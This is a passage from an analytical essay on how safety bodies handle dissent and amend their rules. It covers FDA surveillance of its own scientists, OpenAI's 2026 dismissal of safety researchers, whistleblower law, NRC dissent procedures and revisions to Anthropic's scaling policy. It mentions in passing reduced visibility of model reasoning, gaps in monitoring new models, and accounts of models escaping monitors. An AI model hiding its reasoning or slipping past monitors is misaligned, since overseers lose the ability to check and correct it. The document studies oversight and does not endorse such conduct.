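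Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, explained why such a body may not notice what it is doing. He used the term "defensive routine" for any habit that spares people embarrassment but also keeps them from finding its cause. For example, a manager sends a mixed message, acts as if it were consistent, and makes the inconsistency impossible to discuss. Nobody can then mention that the subject is off limits. Similarly, a committee might hold a meeting to ask for honest feedback on its framework after moving the last person who gave any to another team. Everyone knows what happened to that person, but nobody mentions it at the meeting.

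Argyris worked mainly from case studies and transcripts, and his theory is hard to test because a believer can treat managers' denials of defensiveness as more defensiveness. A safer test is how a body handled the substance of a complaint. If it spent months investigating the complainant and never examined the rule, that is good evidence of a problem, whatever its managers felt.

### How the FDA came to read its scientists' emails

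The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold, went through almost the whole sequence. In October 2008, nine of its scientists wrote to Congress that managers had overruled their scientific objections and pressed them to approve devices they considered unsafe or ineffective, including some for detecting cancer. A few months later, the scientists took the complaint to President-elect Obama's transition team.

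In March 2010 the *New York Times* described a dispute inside the FDA about using CT scans, which expose patients to radiation, to screen healthy people for colon cancer. GE Healthcare, which had asked the agency to approve a scanner for that use, complained that someone had leaked confidential material from its application. US law forbids FDA staff to reveal companies' trade secrets, so the agency had a legitimate reason to look for the source.

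In April 2010 the FDA installed monitoring software on the computer of Robert Smith, one of the scientists, and later on those of four others. The software recorded their keystrokes, copied their emails and took screenshots. It collected messages to congressional staff and to the scientists' lawyers, as well as draft complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that protects government whistleblowers. In May the health department's Inspector General declined to open a criminal investigation into the leak, pointing out that the law can protect disclosures about public safety to Congress and the press. The FDA continued to monitor the scientists.

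The scale of the operation became public when a contractor accidentally put about 80,000 pages of the captured material online. Eric Lichtblau and Scott Shane described the operation in the *New York Times* in July 2012. FDA officials had started by looking for a leak, but they went on to list 21 critics of the agency, including employees, congressional staff, academics and journalists, whom they suspected of working together to spread "defamatory" information about it.

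The Inspector General's review, published in February 2014, found that the FDA had reasonable grounds to worry that someone was disclosing confidential information. The review also found that the agency had not properly considered beforehand, with timely legal advice, whether such intrusive monitoring was the right tool or how to keep it within the limits on government searches. In the same month, staff for Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley published a harsher report, *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA*, which criticised the agency for starting the monitoring without adequate written rules and without safeguards for legally protected communications. By then the FDA had adopted interim rules on monitoring its staff.

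Six FDA scientists and doctors sued in January 2012, alleging that information from the surveillance contributed to their harassment or dismissal. Neither of the 2014 reports was meant to determine whether the scientists had been right about the devices. The Office of Special Counsel decided in 2012, more than three years after the first letter to Congress, that their warnings deserved a full investigation. The FDA might have found both the leak and any faulty approvals if it had assigned different people to investigate each in 2008 and 2010.

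### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' written reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

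Korbak, Wang and Balesni each reported a different reason for their dismissal from OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In a post quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said he was accused of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied it and called the dismissals "pretextual".

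OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. ABC News quoted its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust". An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

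Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* account of the inquiry. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about Astra described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Its security staff reportedly asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some messages had been set to disappear.

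The researchers had already put their own case to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being the source of the article, which they say damaged their own efforts to limit models that are hard to monitor. They explain that Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Their wider complaint is about the effect on everyone else:

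> "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal"

then, they argue, the remaining staff can only guess where the line is. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The two sides may disagree less about what happened than their statements suggest. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and kept his managers informed. So he did share something, and OpenAI may think what remained was still sensitive. Korbak and colleagues also write that the company was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI calls the same policies clear. Anyone who could read the policies as they stood in August, with their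 dates, could probably settle that point quickly.

No one can tell from disappearing messages whether the researchers leaked anything. The claim of a pretext would be much stronger if OpenAI had caught other employees in similar breaches and kept them on, particularly employees who had not campaigned on safety, and weaker if it had dismissed people in other departments for the same thing. No figures on this are public, and employers often have legal reasons not to discuss former staff.

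There is also no published evidence on whether OpenAI's remaining staff have become more afraid to speak. The researchers' prediction is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because even a justified dismissal frightens people who don't know the reason for it. OpenAI could reduce that fear without releasing private details by letting the SSC or an outside lawyer examine the evidence and publish a short finding.

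Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move quickly to ship models on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in August when it answered an earlier letter from Casar, whose office (2026) called that answer "insufficient".

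By early December, neither OpenAI's answers to the lawmakers nor any reply from the three oversight groups was public. The research leader did write in the memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, and OpenAI repeated its commitment to outside evaluators. The SSC's silence matters most here, because the two employees had warned about the same monitoring gap that the company closed after the attack, and the committee has an obvious interest in learning why their warnings had no effect.

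OpenAI had had a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks, though Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what information was involved (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also claimed that such discussions were normal at the company and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this (thezvi, *OpenAI #8*). Two disputes over the same boundary in two and a half years suggest that the company had still not made it clear enough, whoever was right each time.

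### When a body has reason to be wary

Some critics do act in bad faith. The boiler company whose executives helped arrange a damaging interpretation of a safety code also presented its concern as a technical question. An employee facing dismissal for poor work may raise a safety concern to keep their job, and a company may encourage complaints to slow down a competitor. Companies typically substantiate somewhat fewer than half of the reports they receive through hotlines, according to NAVEX, which runs such systems. Most of the rest are probably mistaken or lack enough evidence, but investigating them still takes time.

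Some information also has to stay secret. A biological safety test may contain instructions that would help someone make a weapon, and an account of how a model escaped its monitors could help others build one that does the same. OpenAI had particular cause for alarm in autumn 2026. Free Press Journal reports that an engineer at the company had been arrested weeks before the dismissals for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A security team in that position would be negligent if it ignored an apparent leak of model designs.

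Neither point justifies ignoring the complaint. A person with a grudge can be right about a test, and a committee can check the test without judging the person. The need for secrecy is a reason to give critics a secure place to take their concerns. Without one, they can only stay silent or make an unauthorised disclosure, and the body will end up treating its most determined critics as security risks.

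### Rules on what staff may share

The simplest protection is a written rule on what employees may disclose, to whom, and who can give permission. For ambiguous cases, an employee who asks for clearance in writing should get an answer within a few days, and the company should not punish anyone for following a manager's approval that it later regrets. Such a rule also protects the company, because it makes a deliberate leak much easier to distinguish from a misunderstanding.

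AI companies' rules on what staff may say have often been too broad. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They thought internal channels were not enough because the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI risks, and that the company's communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what they could publish.

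A month later, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI had made staff accept illegally restrictive severance and nondisclosure terms (Press Herald, 2024). At about the same time, senators asked the company about its policies, including whether it followed the rules it imposed on its own suppliers, who had to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers (Office of Senator Schatz). OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The dispute two years later was about communication with outside researchers during everyday technical work, which a whistleblowing policy doesn't necessarily cover.

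### Reporting around the person accused

Complaints about a head of safety should go to someone else. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying it. Reports about that officer's own conduct go to one or more board members. Anthropic also promised to protect people who report from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

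There is little public evidence of how well this channel works. When Anthropic published that version, it disclosed a few lapses under the previous one, including a set of evaluations finished three days late. The company found these lapses in its own review, so they show some willingness to admit small faults, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a junior employee could successfully report a large one.

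California turned parts of this approach into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that it has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to act. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

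The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must update anyone who files a report every month and brief their officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. The Attorney General will start publishing anonymised figures on reports in 2027, so nobody can yet say how often people use the law or what happens to them when they do.

It is unclear whether the law would have helped the three OpenAI researchers. It does not protect a conversation with METR or a message to a researcher at Redwood, even one that is useful to safety, because neither organisation is a public authority or part of the company. It would more likely cover a report to the SSC, but the researchers sent their letter after they had lost their jobs, and it was mostly about unclear norms.

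A larger gap in both SB 53 and the RSP channel is that they are built mainly for people who believe someone has broken a rule or created a grave danger. The tester who thinks a cyber test is useless may have neither complaint, since the company is following its framework. She needs a procedure for saying that the framework is wrong.

### Formal dissent at the US nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants, has procedures of this kind for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with a document before it is final can file a non-concurrence. The written objection stays with the document, and managers have to answer it in writing before they sign. This ensures that the person making the decision sees the objection, which might otherwise not reach them.

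An employee who objects to an established decision or policy can file a differing professional opinion. The agency sets up a small panel of people not involved in the decision, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel examines the technical question and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to a higher level and can ask the agency to make the case file public.

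Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast, used this procedure in July 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults, which the owner and the agency had learned more about since the plant was licensed. The panel disagreed, and the agency's executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014. Specialists still had to answer his argument on its merits, and outsiders could later read both sides.

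It also took fourteen months. AI safety tests can go out of date sooner than that, so an AI company copying the procedure would need to make it much faster. For example, a panel could have two weeks to consider a disputed test, with a temporary safeguard in place if the objection concerned an imminent release. A safety committee could adopt the non-concurrence procedure more easily. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would only have to attach any written dissent to the recommendation it sends to leadership, and send the SSC a copy of the dissent.

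Formal procedures don't remove the fear of reprisal. An internal NRC study in 2018 found that some employees who raised differing views reported retaliation, and that other employees kept quiet because they expected it. The agency had run programmes for raising such views for decades and told its managers to welcome dissent. A newer body with only a sentence about open culture in its framework should expect to do worse.

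### What happens to people who speak up

Survey evidence from the rest of the US government is similar. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced threats or reprisals. These are self-reports, and some employees may have mistaken ordinary criticism for punishment.

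The results look worse in companies, though the cases are more extreme. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees named in the public record as having exposed a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had seen their duties significantly changed. The sample leaves out people who reported a small problem and got a polite answer, so this is not the risk a typical complainant faces. It may be closer to the risk for someone who accuses an AI company of concealing a serious danger.

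Legal protection has been a weak remedy. Richard Moberly (2007) examined the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower provisions. Employees won 3.6% of the cases decided by Labor Department investigators and 6.5% of those that went on to the department's administrative judges. Many claims were probably weak, but Moberly also found that officials read the law narrowly and often rejected claims on procedural grounds. Sarbanes-Oxley gave employees a favourable burden of proof, as SB 53 does, so that feature alone is unlikely to make much difference.

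There is better evidence that internal channels are useful, at least to the organisations that run them. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through NAVEX's systems at more than a thousand US companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. This doesn't prove that the reports caused the improvement, since well-run companies may attract more of them, but a low count is poor evidence that a company has few problems. The directors who receive SB 53's quarterly briefings could ask how many reports and written dissents came from each safety team, and if the number fell sharply after a dismissal, they could ask the staff why.

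## Who may change the rules, and by what vote

The tester with the useless cyber test might convince every specialist who hears her case and still see the test run again next month, because none of them has the authority to change the framework. The amendment rule determines who has that authority. A full rule specifies who may propose a change, whom they must consult, who approves it and by what vote, how much notice everyone else gets, and what the body must publish.

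The right to propose a rule change can matter as much as the right to vote on it. A sole proposer can preserve a faulty rule by proposing nothing. "Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo" (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) showed that a sole proposer can also influence what replaces it. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10. The present rule is at 9, the directors want 6, and the chief executive, who alone may propose changes, wants 3. If the chief executive proposes 4, the directors accept, because 4 is closer to 6 than 9 is. If the present rule were at 7, they would reject the same proposal. The worse the existing rule is for the directors, the more the proposer can get, at least if the directors can only accept or reject.

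### Anthropic's clause and how Anthropic has used it

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

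The clause sets no special majority or minimum notice period, and it gives staff no right to propose changes. It requires a record of what changed but not why, though Anthropic has usually explained its reasons. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. A US federal agency, by contrast, normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, and publish the final text at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

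Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times since September 2023, including four times in the nineteen weeks after version 3.0. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the text of each change.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer prescribed methods; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed |
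| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unilateral commitment to stop without adequate safeguards; regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
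| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; a statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | LTBT may request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; full Risk Reports for at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance; disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

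Several of these changes could be either corrections or dilutions. Anthropic ran evaluations late in 2024 and then doubled the permitted interval between tests. Although the change looks bad, Anthropic (2026) gives a sensible reason for it in its public log of revisions: the short interval produced rushed tests. Version 2.2 weakened a security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The timing justifies suspicion, but the argument is specific enough for a security expert to check.

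The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant overall progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of individual researchers. Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that whatever is holding progress back may continue to do so, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Crossing this threshold triggers Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay. Outsiders can follow each change in the changelog, which is a strength of the procedure, but nobody outside the company had a chance to object beforehand.

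### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment with two lists: what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry should do but "cannot commit to following" alone.

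Anthropic must still delay in some cases. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must delay until it can match them. It has no duty to stop in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation that worries most people.

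In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before the slower laboratory trials finished. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but it found Washington more interested in competitiveness. It also thought that building the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for any company alone. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

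All this rested on an argument about competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment. A promise to stop matters only if keeping it might one day require a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time seemed to be approaching. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It also said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

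*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, offers the main defence. Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

The defence is right about the text, but it also means the old commitment was always weaker than it sounded, because the company that made it could rewrite it. Anthropic still deserves credit for making the change openly. It could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. OpenAI, by contrast, did not amend its framework when Astra reached the Critical level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than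 commitments a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The argument from competition supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the commitment and added an exception for that situation, with the LTBT deciding whether the evidence justified using it.

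Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). This counts against the suspicion that a company without a binding commitment would never stop. The pause may also have cost less than the argument from competition implies, since Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the company's shares jumped on the news, though a share price is weak evidence of what a long delay would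 cost.

But the pause is voluntary, so the people who began it can end it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argues for a slower pace and laws to enforce it. He hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. If the company adds them to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it can remove them by the same procedure it used in February.

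### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Seven parties may propose updates to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so no single executive can keep a faulty rule in place by staying silent. OpenAI must also give public reasons for material changes, which Anthropic's clause does not require, but it has 30 days to do so, and people may learn of a change only after the company has relied on it. Anthropic's clause is stronger on approval because its executives need the board's consent, whereas OpenAI's leadership can change the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework on its own.

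The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, gives much less detail. The company expects to revise the framework as the science improves. The framework names the internal councils that approve the company's response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, but it sets out no comparable procedure for changing the framework itself, so an outsider can't tell whether a revision needed a council's agreement or only a manager's.

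California's SB 53 partly fills these gaps. A large developer that materially changes the safety framework it publishes under the act must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for such laws, so the duty may not apply to the RSP. The law also lets each company decide who approves a change and by what vote.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

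Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust only has a right to be consulted on the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it can elect a majority of the directors who vote on that policy. Its influence depends on whether it fills those seats and on who can change the trust.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes a board of seven seats, four of them for the trust's appointees. In early October 2026, one of those four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. The chief executive could therefore have proposed a change to the RSP and passed it even if every director the trust had appointed voted against it. There is no sign that this happened, but the trust had temporarily lost its majority without anyone amending a rule.

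*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. As a "failsafe", a supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, and the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never published the details, and so had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Two years of larger formal powers did not answer this objection. Because the stockholders' override was not in the company's certificate of incorporation, loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

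Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 changed who holds the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. Employees other than the founders get a class of shares that vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

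If that reading is right, the new structure protects the trust well from outside investors, who might want faster releases but can't outvote the founders, and much less well from the people whose work the trust is supposed to oversee. The need for employees' support is a real check, since many joined because of the company's safety mission, but they also own shares whose value may depend on the next release. The founders' power is limited too, because their special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

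### When a voting rule protects itself

In "Choosing How to Choose" (2004), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson model how groups choose their own voting rules. A proposal passes if at least *s* members vote for it. Members don't know which proposals will come up, but each has some idea of how often they will favour one. Those who expect to favour most proposals want a low *s*, and those who expect to oppose most want a high one. Changing *s* takes *S* votes. Barberà and Jackson call the pair a constitution, and it is self-stable if no other value of *s* could win *S* votes against the current one.

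Suppose a nine-member safety committee votes on whether to approve releases. Five members want a release to need 5 votes, three want 6, and one wants 7. The current rule is 6. If someone proposes lowering it to 5, the five members who want 5 vote in favour. The other four vote against, because three want 6 and the fourth prefers 6 to 5. The proposal passes if changing the rule takes 5 votes (*S* = 5), but fails by one vote if *S* is 6. A proposal to raise the rule to 7 would get only one vote, so the constitution is self-stable when *S* is 6.

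The result can also depend on the rule the committee starts with. Suppose the committee has no separate *S* and uses its current rule to change that rule. A committee that starts at 6 stays there, because only five members want to lower it. One that starts at 5 also stays there, because only four want to raise it. So the same nine people, with the same opinions, can keep either rule permanently, depending on which one the founders chose. A rule of 7 would not last, since eight members would vote to lower it to 6.

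Suppose an oversight body needs *s* votes to approve a release and *S* votes to change *s*. A high *S* gives little protection if five votes can change *S* itself. Five members can vote at one meeting to lower *S* from 6 to 5. At the next, they can lower *s* from 6 to 5 and then approve a release over four objections. The high *S* delays them by only one meeting. To prevent this, changing *S* must also take 6 votes.

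Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report by themselves. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve explicitly. This gives the trust a veto over the kind of decision where the company is most likely to fool itself. But the board can amend the policy after merely consulting the trust, so if the trustees refused their approval, the board could remove the requirement and proceed. The trust could replace some directors in response, but it would need to act in time. A simple improvement would be to require the trust's consent for any amendment that reduces its powers.

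OpenAI's SSC is similarly exposed, because the OpenAI Foundation's board can change the committee's authority. The required notice to California's Attorney General still helps if outsiders learn of it, because it gives them time to object. A high vote requirement gives little protection if the overseen party can choose the voters, as the steel companies did in *Allied Tube* when they packed a meeting.

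### Making rules easier to tighten than to loosen

Many people first think of requiring more votes to loosen a rule than to tighten one. A committee of nine, for example, could require five votes to tighten a rule and seven to loosen it.

Suppose each member independently judges a proposal correctly 70% of the time. If loosening a rule takes five votes, the committee passes 90% of proposals that would correct a mistaken rule and about 10% of those that would weaken a sound one. If it takes seven, the committee passes only 46% of the good proposals but fewer than 1% of the bad ones. With equal numbers of good and bad proposals, requiring seven votes is better if weakening a sound rule does at least about five times as much harm as keeping a mistaken one. This is easy to believe for a rule on safeguards against biological weapons, but much less so for a rule on the format of a safety report.

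The calculation overstates the benefit of requiring seven votes rather than five, because members' mistakes are rarely independent. If the company appoints all nine members and they rely on the same briefing from its staff, seven may make the same mistake nearly as often as five.

US appliance law has had a strict version of this asymmetry since 1987. The Department of Energy may tighten a minimum efficiency standard but may not loosen it. When the department tried to replace a new standard for central air conditioners with a weaker one, a federal appeals court stopped it in 2004. But in 2020 the department found a way around the law for dishwashers. Responding to complaints that efficient machines took too long, it created a new category for machines with a normal cycle of an hour or less and set no standard for them. It later reversed that decision, and the dispute went to court. The department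 had no direct way to relax the old standard a little, so it removed the limit altogether for some machines.

AI rules would offer many chances for this sort of reclassification, because it is often unclear whether a change tightens or loosens them. In version 3.0 of the RSP, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The later threshold sounds higher because it requires a model able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but it is lower in another respect because it also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. A company that needed seven votes to loosen a rule and five to tighten it would have reason to describe this change as tightening. Someone other than the company should therefore decide which vote applies, and should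 treat unclear cases as loosening.

The opposite danger is that overly strict requirements build up. Five frightened members can add a requirement the day after an incident, but removing it then takes seven. IRBs accumulated useless requirements even without such a rule, because nobody was blamed for keeping them. A body could reduce this danger by having requirements added in an emergency expire unless a larger majority confirms them.

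Another option is to keep the same voting requirement but require better reasons for a change. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered a traffic safety agency that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Court ruled that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to revoke a rule, just as it does to adopt one, and that this agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags alone. The agency could still drop the requirement if it could justify doing so. Anthropic has a weaker version of this for its published safety goals. It promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it, and it keeps old goals online. No court can enforce that promise, but readers can compare the versions and ask why a goal changed.

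### What national constitutions suggest

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton gathered data on national constitutions since 1789 for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). Half of them lasted no more than about nineteen years. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, up to a point. They argue that pressure for change builds up whatever the amendment rule, and that people who can't amend the text eventually replace it or stop following it. India has amended its constitution more than a hundred times since 1950 and still uses it.

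Countries with stable politics may find it easier both to agree on amendments and to keep their constitutions. Survival is also a doubtful measure of success for a safety rule, since a company could keep a framework for decades by weakening it whenever it became inconvenient. The formal rule may matter less than it seems. Ginsburg and Melton found in 2015 that habits of amendment were a better predictor of how often countries changed their constitutions than the difficulty of the procedure was. An AI company in the habit of revising its framework monthly might likewise get used to the votes that a stricter clause required.

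Even so, the findings are a reason not to make a whole safety framework hard to change. The details that go out of date fastest, such as particular tests, need an easy amendment procedure, while the power to halt a release and the amendment rule itself need a hard one. Canada's constitution works roughly like this. Most major amendments require the approval of the federal parliament and two-thirds of the provinces, which together must have at least half the population. A few subjects require every province to agree, and one of these is the amending formula, so a smaller majority can't first loosen the requirements. The risk of requiring unanimity became clear in 1990, when the Meech Lake Accord, a package of reforms, failed because two provinces had not approved it by the deadline. A safety body that copies the Canadian design should require unanimity for very few rules, because any mistake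 in them may be permanent.

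## Term limits and rotation of members

Making rules easy to amend does little good if the members who vote on amendments wrote the faulty rule and don't want to admit the mistake. Replacing those members may help, and it can also weaken the body's ties to the party it oversees. But new members know less than the people they replace, and whoever picks them gains influence over the body.

### What replacing members can correct

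People find it hard to give up on their own decisions. In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between two parts of an imaginary company. Students who had already backed one part and then learned that it was doing badly gave it more money than students who had inherited the same failing choice from someone else. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. Banks in trouble also tend to replace their managers, so the new managers' lack of attachment to the old loans may not fully explain the write-offs.

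Members may also report problems more readily if they know a successor is coming. Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) studied a bank in Argentina that normally moved loan officers to new borrowers after three years. Officers who expected to move soon reported more bad news, and their reports were more accurate. They apparently preferred to admit a problem themselves rather than let a successor find it. A safety committee member who must hand over the files next year has a similar reason to report that a test has stopped working.

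Rotation is less effective against capture, because a company can replace one friendly member with another. If a term limit had forced McDonnell & Miller's vice-president off the boiler code subcommittee, the company could have proposed a colleague. A standards committee worried about capture should limit how long an employer can hold a seat, as well as how long a person can.

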